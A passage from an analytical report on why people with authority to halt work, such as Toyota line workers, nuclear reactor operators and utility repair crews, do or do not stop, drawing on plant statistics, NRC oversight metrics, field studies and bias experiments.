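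The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, but the line usually keeps moving, according to Lean Blog (2026). A signboard shows the workstation's number, and the team leader hurries there. A visitor to a Toyota plant, writing in Lean Blog (2012), saw leaders arrive within seconds and reported about one leader for every eight workers. If the leader solves the problem in time, production continues. Otherwise the line stops at the next fixed position, the point where workers complete a job. Managers then get involved one level at a time, and the plant manager may eventually come to the spot, according to The Systems Thinker (2010).

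At Toyota, pulling the cord is mainly a call for help. The line stops only if the help comes too late or isn't enough. A false alarm usually takes no more than a few seconds of a team leader's time, so workers can pull the cord on weak evidence, but Toyota has to employ enough team leaders to respond.

The principle comes from the self-stopping looms of Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota. His Type G loom of 1924 let one person look after several machines, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026). On the assembly line, workers have to spot many faults themselves.

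### How often Toyota's workers pull the cord

In *Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, a Detroit News article from about 2004, Tierney reported that Georgetown's workers pulled the cord 2,500 times a shift. The plant's website gave 5,000 pulls a day, which agrees with Tierney's figure if the plant ran two shifts. The plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, so workers pulled the cord about two and a half times per vehicle.

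Very few of these pulls stopped the line. Tierney reported six to eight minutes of stoppages a shift but not how many stoppages there were. At 55 seconds a car, one line could build only about 1,050 cars in two eight-hour shifts, so the plant must have had at least two lines. If each of two lines stopped for six to eight minutes, the total was 12 to 16 minutes. At an assumed 20 seconds per stop, that makes 36 to 48 stops, or less than 2% of the 2,500 pulls. Even at five seconds per stop, the share would be below 8%.

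Tierney reported that 95% of the cars came off the line needing no further work, which gives some indication of how many problems got past the workers. At 2,000 cars a day, about 100 did need more work. These were not necessarily all missed stops, because the worker at the station may have had no way to see the defect, or the team leader may have chosen to leave the repair until later.

General Motors had installed andon cords at its plant in Oshawa, Canada, about a year and a half before Tierney's article. A supervisor there told her that workers used to pull them 17 times a day and that the plant was now aiming for six. Yet Oshawa had won an award from J.D. Power, a market research firm, for the best quality in North America in 2003. So a plant can build very good cars with about one three-hundredth as many pulls as Georgetown. Oshawa's workers may have met fewer problems or handled them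 without the cord.

A target of six pulls a day is risky because workers can meet it either by preventing faults or by ignoring them. Tierney warned that the target might encourage them to look less carefully. Georgetown's manager, Gary Convis, thought that a line running 100% of the time meant something was wrong, because no factory is perfect. Miller cites Taiichi Ohno, an architect of Toyota's production system, as similarly saying that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad.

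### Toyota's thousands and Ford's two

Writers on manufacturing often contrast Toyota's thousands of cord pulls a week with two at a Ford plant. The comparison comes from a BBC article, *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), which gave 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's Georgetown plant and two at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes blamed "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers, but named no source for either number.

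| Plant | Pulls as reported | Pulls in a five-day week |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, Georgetown (Tierney) | 2,500 a shift | 25,000, with two shifts a day |
| Toyota, Georgetown (plant website, in Miller) | 5,000 a day | 25,000 |
| Toyota, Georgetown (Schifferes) | 2,000 a week | 2,000 |
| GM, Oshawa (Tierney) | 17 a day | 85 |
| Ford, Dearborn (Schifferes) | 2 a week | 2 |

Schifferes's figure for Toyota is less than a tenth of the other two. He might have been counting stops, but 2,000 stops a week would be 200 a shift, and each could have lasted less than five seconds. More likely, the number covers only part of the plant or is a mistake. Any of these figures would leave a large gap between Toyota and Ford, but nobody has published a second count from Dearborn to confirm that workers there pulled the cord only twice a week.

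Even workers who trust their managers may rarely pull the cord if nobody is free to answer it. Mark Graban, who helped spread the comparison in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), returned to it in Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026). Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders to answer the cord. Ford's finance staff then compared Dearborn with a sister plant that had similar output and quality without team leaders, which made the role harder to justify.

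Under this explanation, the workers could have known that something was wrong, without fearing punishment, but expected no help. A promise not to punish them would then have made little difference, whereas hiring more team leaders might have helped.

Graban later asked former Ford employees whether things had improved. They mostly told him that the culture got better under Alan Mulally, Ford's chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and that much of the gain has since disappeared. But almost all of them had left Ford between 2003 and 2008, so, as he points out, they were describing most of this from outside. None gave him a newer count of pulls.

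GM's joint venture with Toyota is some evidence against blaming the workforce. In 1984 the two companies took over a failing GM plant in Fremont, California. According to Tierney, its unionised workers began to make good cars under Toyota's management. GM was slow to apply the lesson at its other plants.

### Reactor scrams since 2011

American reactor operators can trip the reactor without asking permission, and the NRC counts these manual trips as well as automatic ones. *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* explains that NRC staff identify unplanned rapid shutdowns from the event reports that plants must file. This takes some judgement, because it may be unclear from a report whether the reactor was running or how far ahead the crew had planned the shutdown.

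*Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on NukeWorker, a website for nuclear workers, lists 779 scrams from January 2011 into 2026. Automatic protection started 464 of them, and operators started the other 315 (40%).

Scrams have become less common. The total peaked at 69 in 2013 and averaged 41 a year from 2021 to 2025, compared with about 55 a year over the previous ten years. Some reactors closed during this time, which explains part of the fall. The longer trend is steeper. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) counted 92 scrams in 2000, though perhaps by slightly different rules.

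Equipment faults have probably become rarer, but the totals are not proof, because more hesitant operators could also lower them. Hesitation would do so only when the reactor never tripped at all. In many cases, automatic protection would trip the reactor a little later, and that trip would still be counted.

The 40% share does not measure how often operators acted when they should have. When a fault pushes a reading past its limit in a second, the protection system trips the reactor before anyone could reach the switch, and the trip is recorded as automatic. A trip is also recorded as automatic if the crew watches a reading climb for ten minutes and does nothing. If a crew carries on despite its doubts and no trip follows, the case does not appear in the data. The missed stop at Watts Bar was one such case.

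The same tally gives a better idea of what a trip costs. Over the past five years, reactors have taken an average of 11 days to return to 95% power. At the earlier estimate of almost $1 million a day for a large reactor, that comes to about $10 million if the plant sells nothing in the meantime. The true cost of deciding to trip is usually lower, because plants sell some electricity while they build up power, and some of the 11 days go on repairs that the plant would have needed anyway.

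### The argument over counting manual scrams

In April 2000 the NRC began a new system of rating plants, partly by the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is a year for a reactor that runs 80% of the time. Manual and automatic scrams count equally. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), a plant with more than three may receive extra oversight, with further limits at six and 25.

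On 13 March, less than three weeks before the system started, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to leave out manual scrams, arguing that counting them would give operators a reason not to trip the reactor. The commissioners responded in their written votes, which the NRC published in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000).

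The letter surprised Commissioner Merrifield. When he had raised the question at a meeting about a year earlier, nobody from the NRC staff, NEI or the Union of Concerned Scientists had expected side effects, and neither had the managers he met on plant visits. Chairman Meserve noted that NEI's representative had not mentioned the problem at a public meeting days before the letter, and that plant owners seemed to disagree about whether it mattered. Meserve was reluctant to change the measure so soon before its introduction.

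Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic. He had warned for several years that simply counting manual scrams could restrict operators, and he wanted the NRC to look at what had led an operator to trip the reactor. All five commissioners agreed to include manual scrams at first and have the staff study the matter.

The industry then proposed a replacement, which the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes. Plants would count "unplanned reactor shutdowns", meaning any response to abnormal conditions that shut the reactor down within 15 minutes, by whatever method. Thirteen plants tried this for six months from October 2000, while still reporting scrams as usual.

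Both methods counted the same eight events. But when NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams from 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A small change of wording would have captured six of these, but nobody could find a simple way to include the other seven. In March 2002 the NRC decided to keep the original measure. It concluded that the replacement did not resolve the concern about operators and would probably increase any side effects.

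The NRC was probably right that the replacement would not help. Most manual trips shut the reactor down well within 15 minutes, so an operator worried about the plant's score would still have had a reason to wait. The time limit might also have tempted crews to bring the reactor down slowly so that the shutdown would not count. A weaker version of that temptation exists under the current rules, because unplanned power cuts of more than 20% that are not scrams go into a separate measure, where the limit is six a year instead of three.

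### Did the count change what operators did?

Nobody appears to have measured the effect the industry feared. The pilot could not have detected it, because the NRC continued to rate the 13 plants by the old measure, so their operators' incentives did not change. Eight scrams would also have been too few to show a change. The NRC's current explanation of the measure mentions the industry's concern and the pilot, but no other test.

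The incentive is small for most crews. A reactor that runs for 8,000 hours in a year scores 2.6 after three scrams (3 × 7,000/8,000) and 3.5 after four, so it exceeds the limit only on the fourth. At the recent national average of 41 scrams a year, a reactor averages fewer than one every two years. A reactor that has been out of service for much of the year can exceed the limit with fewer scrams. With only 2,500 hours of operation, it would score 5.6 after two.

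Waiting also improves the score only if the reactor never trips, because automatic and manual scrams count equally. The measure therefore adds to F, the blame for a false stop, but adds nothing when the danger is real and the reactor would have tripped anyway. It gives operators the most reason to wait when they are unsure, which is when they are supposed to shut down under the industry's own doctrine.

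Researchers could look for the effect by comparing reactors that have already had three scrams in the past year with those that have had none. If the count discourages operators, manual trips should make up a smaller share of scrams at the reactors close to the limit. But if scrams occurred at random at the recent rate, only about one reactor a year would have three or more, so collecting enough cases would take decades.

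Plant managers could also put pressure on operators well before the fourth scram, because they may have targets of their own. The NRC's limits would then understate the incentive. Interviews with operators might reveal such pressure, which cannot be seen in scram counts.

### The 2026 proposal on complicated scrams

A second NRC measure counts complicated scrams, in which something else also goes wrong, such as a loss of the main water supply to the steam generators. It replaced an earlier measure in 2007, after plants repeatedly asked the NRC what to count. A plant exceeds the limit if it has more than one complicated scram in a year.

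NEI now wants the NRC to drop this measure. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the measure duplicates other checks, since the main measure already includes every unplanned scram and inspectors follow up each one. The measure also still causes confusion. Plants have formally asked the NRC to clarify its performance measures eight times since 2022, and four of those requests were about complicated scrams. The proposal is part of a wider NRC review of reactor oversight, under a law and a presidential order that call for less duplication.

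Before introducing the measure, the NRC tested it on past events from 2003 to 2006. It picked out all the scrams that the agency had separately judged to be serious, wherever there was enough information to tell. Riti counters that the NRC would have noticed such events without it.

The fear of discouraging operators has almost disappeared from the argument. Riti mentions it only as one of the problems with the measure the NRC replaced in 2007. NEI's case now relies on the main measure counting all scrams, "manual and automatic", which NEI objected to in 2000.

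### A count that includes the failures

Emergency exercises avoid the main weakness of these counts, because the people who write them know when the crew should act. American nuclear plants hold exercises in which staff must decide how serious a simulated emergency is, notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public. When the NRC chose a standard for this work, it used inspection reports for 1994 to 1997 and found 51 failures in about 1,410 opportunities, an estimated success rate of 96%.

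The estimate is rough because the NRC assumed that every exercise contained ten opportunities and that staff had succeeded whenever an inspector did not report a problem. If inspectors missed any failures, the true rate would be lower. The agency set the standard at 90%, and a plant that falls below it can expect closer oversight.

Plants can improve this score by holding more exercises, so that a few failures make up a smaller share of the total. Some NRC staff worried that this would make the figure less meaningful, but the agency decided that the extra practice was good. A plant can improve its scram score, however, by shutting down less often, even if some of the shutdowns it avoids are needed.

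The NRC also saw that a plant could put the same few people through "numerous 'dress rehearsals'" and send them to the exercise every year. So it added a second measure that requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to take part in exercises.

These exercises test whether staff raise the alarm, not whether they shut down the reactor. But trainers could count decisions to shut down in the same way, by writing simulator sessions in which a reading passes the point where the crew should act. Some usable data may already exist, since the NRC's *Data* page offers results from operators' simulator training up to April 2019. Crews would probably do better in a simulator than on an ordinary night, because they expect something to go wrong and an unnecessary shutdown doesn't reduce the company's electricity output.

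## Interviews and field studies of people who may stop work

Counts of stops don't show why people carried on when they could have stopped, so researchers have interviewed workers and managers and, in one case, ridden along with repair crews. Interviews tend to make reluctance look like a larger part of the problem than it is, because people can only explain why they hesitated over a danger they had noticed. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, could not have told an interviewer why they hesitated at 15:30, because they did not yet know that their grid was failing.

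### What gas workers said

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with people in various jobs in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They asked what makes it easier or harder for workers to stop a task they consider unsafe. The discussions therefore mainly concern deciding, the third of the four intervals.

Some obstacles were personal or social. Workers worried about how others would react, disagreed about whether a task was dangerous, or doubted that anyone would believe them. Experience and job security also mattered. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written rule or stop-work policy that workers could cite as their reason.

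Weber and colleagues concluded that whether someone stops work depends on more than their willingness to do so. For example, two equally willing workers might each find a worn hose. One has a spare in the truck and a supervisor who agrees that the old hose is dangerous. The other has no spare, works with someone who thinks the hose will last another day, and has a contract that ends next month. The second worker is more likely to carry on, and training in speaking up would not fix the lack of a spare.

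### Fear of retaliation

According to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, many employees in one survey feared retaliation if they stopped work. Their answers indicate how common the fear is, but not how often it prevents a halt. A worker may fear the supervisor's reaction and stop anyway, especially if the worker's own life is in danger. In the operator's threshold, F/(F + M), the fear of retaliation is part of F, and its effect depends on how large M is.

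A survey would be more useful if it asked workers about the last job they thought unsafe, whether they stopped, and what happened next. Researchers could then compare contractors with permanent staff. Contractors may well hesitate more to stop work, because the gas workers mentioned job security, but a general question about fear cannot show whether contractors carry on with jobs they think unsafe more often.

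Co-workers can also punish caution without a manager's involvement. Woods and colleagues describe anaesthetists who order extra tests before an operation because of a slight hint of a problem. Most of these tests find nothing important, and the surgeons resent the delay. An anaesthetist who skips the tests avoids their resentment but might miss an important problem.

### Six crews at a water utility

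For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), the lead researcher spent three months inside a water company. He rode between jobs with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and took notes as they worked. He also interviewed supervisors and safety staff. Some operators worked alone, mostly on small leaks, while others worked in pairs with an excavator and repaired larger pipes. A dispatch office sent them from job to job.

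In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, a researcher recalled overhearing two fairly new workers discuss which jobs they should pass on to another crew. He was there to study how the company's safety system affected its work. He later searched his notes for every case in which a crew considered not finishing a job, or decided not to finish it, at the time and with the people originally assigned. He counted all of these as stop-work decisions, whether or not anyone mentioned safety.

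By this definition, stopping was routine. The lone operators handed over all or part of almost half the jobs he watched, and at least one job stopped on more than half the days. The crew usually called the dispatchers and described what the next crew would need.

| Reason for handing over a job | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Another crew had better equipment | Observed, but one crew in this position carried on |
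| The job needed more people | Observed |
| The job would outlast the shift | Observed |
| The repair would cut off many customers at a busy time, such as dinner | Observed |
| The site was in a rail corridor and nobody had arranged a railway observer | Observed |
| Noise would wake people at night | Mentioned by operators |
| The job was long, not urgent and impossible to leave halfway | Mentioned by operators |
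| The operator was too tired | Mentioned by operators |
| The crew could not find or fix the fault | Mentioned by operators |

The researcher tested the reasons crews gave him by checking whether other crews decided the same way in similar situations, and whether each decision came soon after the crew learned the fact that supposedly caused it. The timing is good evidence that these operators were responding to new information and not waiting for permission.

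Several things made it easy for operators to hand a job back. Members of the public reported most faults, often vaguely, so dispatchers sometimes expected the first crew only to assess what work the site needed. Operators did not have to justify their decisions. They also knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. One operator said that when you stop because you feel unsafe, "people take you seriously."

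Crews found it harder to stop once they had dug a hole, because they would have to fill it in for the next crew to dig out again or leave it open as a danger to the public. They also felt more pressure to continue when customers had no water, and they usually carried on with an urgent job if no better-equipped crew was free. At the most remote depot, workers often heard what had happened to the jobs they had handed back, and were more aware of the extra work that handing them back caused.

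### When stopping would change nothing

Before each hazardous job, the crews had to confirm on a tablet that they had taken every precaution on a list. If they could not meet a requirement, they were supposed to cancel the job or get special permission. All but one crew said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank, and others marked them with a cross. They did the work in much the same way whatever they entered.

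The crews carried on because the next crew would have the same tools and checklist. If the next crew will face exactly the same danger, a halt costs money and prevents nothing, so it is not worthwhile however likely the danger is. A stronger right to stop would not have helped these crews, but a different tool or a corrected checklist might have.

The researcher saw only one case in which a checklist requirement led to a halt. An operator suspected that a job was on railway land, confirmed this at the site and told the dispatchers that he needed a railway observer. He knew the rule without opening the checklist. In this case stopping made the work safer, because the dispatchers could arrange for an observer when the job resumed.

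One operator said that a thorough daily check of a truck, trailer and excavator would take a two-person crew two hours. Crews gave less attention to the slow or difficult items because they expected supervisors and dispatchers to complain about the lost time, and because they did not think they had the skill to judge some of the parts. Pressure to get on with the work therefore made it less likely that anyone would notice a fault and have to consider stopping.

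### Why unused authority is not always a failure

A company whose workers rarely invoke their stop-work authority may be wrong to conclude that they are afraid to use it. When the water crews that Havinga and colleagues studied handed over a job, they mostly thought they were choosing the best way to finish it, and did not see this as a safety decision. A log of formal safety stops would probably have missed nearly all of these cases.

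Suppose that workers at three invented companies each meet 20 dangerous jobs in a month.

| Company | Rescheduled or handed over | Formally stopped | Carried on | Share of dangerous jobs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Company B has three times as many formal stops as Company A, but its workers carry on with more than four times as many dangerous jobs. Company C shows that a lack of formal stops isn't necessarily good news either. To tell A from C, a manager would have to look at the jobs workers handed back and the conditions in which they did the rest.

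However, the figure of almost half the jobs includes decisions made for reasons other than safety. Avoiding a water cut at dinner time is mainly a service to customers, and a crew that leaves a job at the end of its shift may be in no danger. Many of the handovers also happened before the crew had started. An operator gives up very little by declining to start on a leaking pipe, whereas a manager who halts an oil platform interrupts a running operation and has no other crew to pass it to.

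The water crews' experience is closer to the startup at Watts Bar. Waiting for the valve repair there would have meant changing the schedule, and the water company's dispatchers made changes like that every day.

### What people say and what they do

The gas workers described stopping as difficult, while the water crews did it constantly and with little fuss. Andrew Rae co-authored both studies, so the contrast probably does not come from rival schools of research. The studies differ in both industry and method. David Provan, who worked on the focus groups and hosts The Safety of Work, said his team had never watched anyone make a stop-work decision.

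People asked about stopping for safety will probably recall the arguments and awkward phone calls, but they may not think of the time they told the dispatcher that a job needed a bigger crew. Both accounts could then be accurate, because the focus groups would describe the hard decisions and leave out the easy ones that the fieldwork captured.

Fieldwork has its own biases. Local supervisors chose the teams the researcher visited, and might have avoided crews with bad working relationships. Crews may also behave more carefully with a stranger in the truck. But they let him see them tick items they considered impossible, so they were not hiding every departure from the rules.

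Operators did not always do what they told him crews should do. They said that a crew should hand over a job if another crew had more suitable equipment. Yet he watched one crew look for a blockage with older equipment that might damage the pipes around a house. They discussed handing the job over, then changed their plan to reduce the risk and carried on. A survey that let them answer only that they stopped or that they ignored the danger would have misrepresented them.

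Havinga accepted on the podcast that some decisions to stop are difficult. Woods and colleagues retell one from the Apollo 13 moon mission. After an explosion on the spacecraft, flight director Glynn Lunney had to decide whether to close a valve that supplied a fuel cell. Controllers had already closed the valve to another cell, and closing the second would give up two-thirds of the main craft's power supply, even if the oxygen pressure later recovered. The explosion had already shut both valves, but Lunney had no way of knowing this. He had the authority to act and his specialists agreed that he should, but he still asked them repeatedly whether they were sure, which he later called "stalling".

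Lunney had both permission and advice, but he hesitated because he might not be able to undo the decision. A water crew that hands over a job by mistake, by contrast, can get it back the next day.

### The line in the sand

In *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, Hayes studied the managers who directly supervise hazardous work and are the most senior people on shift at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air traffic control organisation. She relied mainly on recorded interviews, supported by observation and documents, and reported the results as stories in the managers' own words. The nuclear station had two reactors and about 650 employees, about 170 of them in operations, according to the book's chapter *At the Nuclear Power Station*.

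When something abnormal happened at the station, the shift managers first made sure that they were complying with the operating instructions. They then set their own limit for that situation, which they called a line in the sand. Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, found that managers in all three organisations set such limits by considering which safety barriers were still in place, and did not try to calculate the risk from first principles. A barrier is anything that keeps a fault from becoming an accident, such as a relief valve or a backup pump.

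In an invented example, one of a plant's two backup pumps breaks down at 14:00. The operating instructions allow the plant to run with the other. The shift manager decides that the crew will shut down if the repair is not finished by 20:00 or if the remaining pump shows any fault. At 17:00 that pump begins to vibrate. Under the rule set three hours earlier, the crew must shut down, so the manager does not have to estimate how likely the pump is to fail or argue about what a shutdown would cost.

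A limit of this kind shortens the time taken to decide, if the manager keeps to it. If Nasdaq's executives had agreed at 11:35 to halt trading in Facebook shares unless brokers were receiving confirmations by 11:50, they would have had to reconsider within 15 minutes.

One of the nuclear managers' stories illustrates the judgement behind these limits, although the manager in it did not describe setting a limit beforehand. During maintenance on one of the two reactors, workers found a failed weld inside it. The people on duty were deciding how to repair it. A shift manager who came on later asked the specialists whether the other reactor, which was still running, could have the same fault, and how severe the damage could credibly have been.

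The specialists could not be sure that the running reactor was sound or rule out a significant release of gas, though the containment that holds in radiation was not at risk. The manager had no procedure to follow. He shut the reactor down, and it stayed off for a week.

Engineers found a similar fault in the second reactor, but their analysis showed that it could not have caused a gas leak, so the halt was a false stop. The station's total capacity was almost 1,000 MW. If the two reactors were the same size, the week's halt lost up to 84,000 megawatt-hours, worth about $3.4 million at the $40 price assumed earlier. The manager told Hayes that, by the balance sheet, "I took the reactor off for no good reason." The site manager openly congratulated him on making the right decision.

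That response lowers F for the manager and for every colleague who hears about it. The specialists' doubt was also enough to justify the halt, unlike the operators' doubts at Watts Bar. But the halt also depended on understanding. Whoever was on duty earlier presumably had the same authority to shut down the second reactor, but that authority was of no use until somebody asked whether the second reactor could have the fault too.

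Hayes deliberately looked at decisions that had gone well, and the managers chose which stories to tell. People probably remember their careful decisions more readily than the times when they reached a limit and moved it. Her interviews are good evidence that experienced managers set limits for themselves, but weaker evidence that they always stick to them.

### Word-for-word compliance

Staff had much less freedom at the nuclear plant in Hirschhorn's 1993 study, where managers insisted on exact compliance and so put them in a double bind. Woods and colleagues summarise the study and quote the plant's workers, but do not state how many Hirschhorn spoke to.

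Operators, mechanics and technicians could be fined personally for errors, yet were unsure how much they were allowed to decide. Hirschhorn wrote that they felt accountable for events they could "neither influence nor control". Staff could ask for a change to a bad procedure, but the process was slow and cumbersome. Woods and colleagues did not find this surprising, because managers who granted changes easily might have seemed to undermine their own policy.

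The workers responded by quietly departing from the procedures to get the work done, while the official policy stayed in place. One of them described this as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said," and Hirschhorn called it a covert work system.

Such a system could make halts less likely in two ways. A worker who stops a job may have to explain how the crew was really doing it, and so expose colleagues to punishment. Managers who believe that everyone follows the procedures will have no reason to correct the bad ones, so the same dangers will return. The water crews did something similar on a smaller scale when they ticked items they considered impossible, because anyone who read their checklists would have thought those precautions were in place.

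Strict procedures can also cause trouble in an emergency. Woods and colleagues cite studies of nuclear operators who used written instructions during simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the instructions after the situation had changed. Others correctly saw that the instructions no longer fitted, but adapted them badly. More freedom to depart from the rules would help the first group, while the second would also need a better understanding of the plant.

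### More authority or clearer limits?

These studies point to different remedies. The gas workers valued stop-work policies they could cite, as long as managers and colleagues supported them. Havinga and colleagues doubt that workers need such policies, or assertiveness training, where stopping is already an ordinary part of the job. They note that this training has made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but that reviews of the wider programmes that include it have not found an improvement in safety.

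They would prefer companies to give workers other ways to complete a job. For example, a procedure could explain what to do when a crew cannot meet one of its requirements, or the company could set up a specialised team to take over certain jobs. Experienced workers could also teach new ones when to hand a job over.

However, the water crews already had real authority to stop work, and dispatchers accepted their decisions. The study had no comparison group without these advantages, so it cannot show that a written policy would be useless at a company where supervisors punish people for stopping. Workers there may need protection before they dare to suggest another way of doing the job.

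Many companies ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues point out that the pledge can be used to hold workers accountable after an accident. It raises M, the blame for a missed stop, but may not reduce the blame for a false one. Safety+Health advises employers to thank workers who stop a job and to investigate whether there was a hazard in each case. An investigation may uncover a danger that others have missed. But the water crews found stopping easy partly because nobody asked them to justify it, so a long inquiry after every halt could discourage future stops.

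Hayes favours clearer limits. She proposes turning the line in the sand into a formal procedure, with steps for deciding how to proceed in an abnormal situation, so that auditors would be able to examine the result. This seems at first to conflict with Hirschhorn's findings, because more paperwork was part of the trouble at the plant he studied.

*Two types of bureaucracy* (1996), a paper on how employees respond to formal rules, offers a way to reconcile Hayes's and Hirschhorn's accounts. It distinguishes rules that help employees master their tasks from rules managers use to force effort and compliance. Hayes's procedure could be the first kind, since it would guide the shift manager's reasoning but let the people who know the situation set the limit. The rules at Hirschhorn's plant prescribed what to do, even in situations their writers had not foreseen.

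The audits could still change how managers behave, because a manager who expects criticism for crossing a written limit can set one so loose that the plant will never reach it. But a limit that the whole crew has seen in writing is harder to change unnoticed during a night shift.

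## Experiments on the decision to stop

An experimenter can present every crew with the same fault and vary only how much blame they expect for stopping, or how their authority to stop is worded. If crews who expected less blame stopped sooner, reluctance would explain the difference, because every crew had the same information. Few experiments have done this with people who hold halt authority in their jobs. Most test one part of the decision, often with students who face no consequences for stopping.

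### Judging a stop by its result

The blame an operator can expect for a false stop depends on how other people judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The doctor had the same information in both versions, and the instructions were to judge the thinking behind the decision. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that the result should not count.

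Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most saw nothing wrong with judging by results, and even the 44 who said the outcome should not count gave higher ratings after a success. Warning managers about the bias may therefore achieve little, because many will think it fair to judge an operator by what happened.

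Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to a false stop. Forty students rated the decision of a man who could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. If he took the $200, he still found out whether the gamble would have won. Taking the $200 resembles a halt because he gives up a possible gain to avoid a risk.

| The man's choice | How the gamble turned out | Nearest equivalent | Average rating (−30 to 30) |
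|---|---|---|---|
| Took the $200 | Would have lost | Necessary halt | 15.1 |
| Took the $200 | Would have won | False stop | 9.3 |
| Gambled | Won | Carrying on without harm | 7.5 |
| Gambled | Lost | Missed stop | −6.5 |

Ratings of the cautious choice fell by almost six points when the gamble would have won, so an operator has reason to expect some criticism for a false stop. But they were still higher than the ratings for gambling and winning. Anyone who cared only about these ratings would have taken the $200 whatever the odds.

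The students rated caution less favorably when neither option was certain. In another version, the man chose between a 25% chance of $200 and a 20% chance of $300. The students rated the riskier choice 12.6 when it won, but the safer choice only 4.5 when it won and the riskier one would have won more. These were choices between prizes, whereas an operator has to accept a certain loss to avoid a larger, uncertain one.

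People also give credit for checking, even when the result can't change the decision. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having cancer, who had agreed with her doctor to start treatment only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray was available, but even a positive result would have raised the chance to only about 17%. When the doctor ordered the X-ray and it came back negative, the students rated the decision 16.8 if she turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. When the doctor skipped it, the ratings were −1.0 and −9.3.

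The students may not have realized that the X-ray could not change the decision. An operator's managers might likewise not realize that another reading could not change the decision to stop, so an operator who expects an inquiry has a reason to ask for even a useless reading first.

These ratings came from people judging strangers on paper. An accident investigator knows much more about the circumstances and has longer to think. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens the bias, and evidence that people rely less on the outcome if they first consider what the decision-maker intended. A company reviewing a halt could apply this by having someone write down what the operator knew at the time, before the reviewers learn whether the danger was real.

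### Several people who could act

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people act more slowly when others could act instead. Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what seemed to be other students. The other voices were recordings, and in one of them the speaker began to sound as if he was having a severe epileptic seizure. Only his microphone was on, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing.

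| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did.

The victim's chance of getting help need not fall as much as each listener's chance of giving it, because a larger group has more people who might act. If each of five listeners independently has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before it ends, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, compared with 85% for a lone listener. The larger group did worse mainly at the start. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but none of the students in the largest groups had.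 This supports the earlier suggestion that sharing the right to stop delays a halt more than it prevents one.

The students who never reported the seizure were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves by overreacting. Misunderstanding also contributed. Of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening.

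Students who thought others were listening said this had made no difference to them, but they were slower on average. Interviews with workers may miss the same influence, since a worker who waited because colleagues were present may sincerely give another reason.

Later research has narrowed the finding. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the emergency was clearly dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further, citing the same analysis as evidence that the presence of others can make people more likely to step in when there is violence or danger.

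An earlier experiment led by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, varied the danger directly. Participants became aware of a man turning violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had someone with them. When he was large and brutish, 44% of those who were alone and 40% of those with someone else went to help.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues used security camera footage to study 219 real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, with an average of 16 bystanders. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help the victim in 90.9% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would do so by about 10%. Most bystanders did nothing, as fewer than four intervened on average.

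This effect should be weaker in a control room crew than it was among Darley and Latané's students, because crew members know each other and can talk. But the early signs of an industrial fault are rarely as clear as a street fight, so crews are most likely to wait for one another near the start, when a halt would do the most good. People who get the same alert in separate places, as OpenAI's three teams might, are in a situation more like the students'.

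### Relying on a machine to notice

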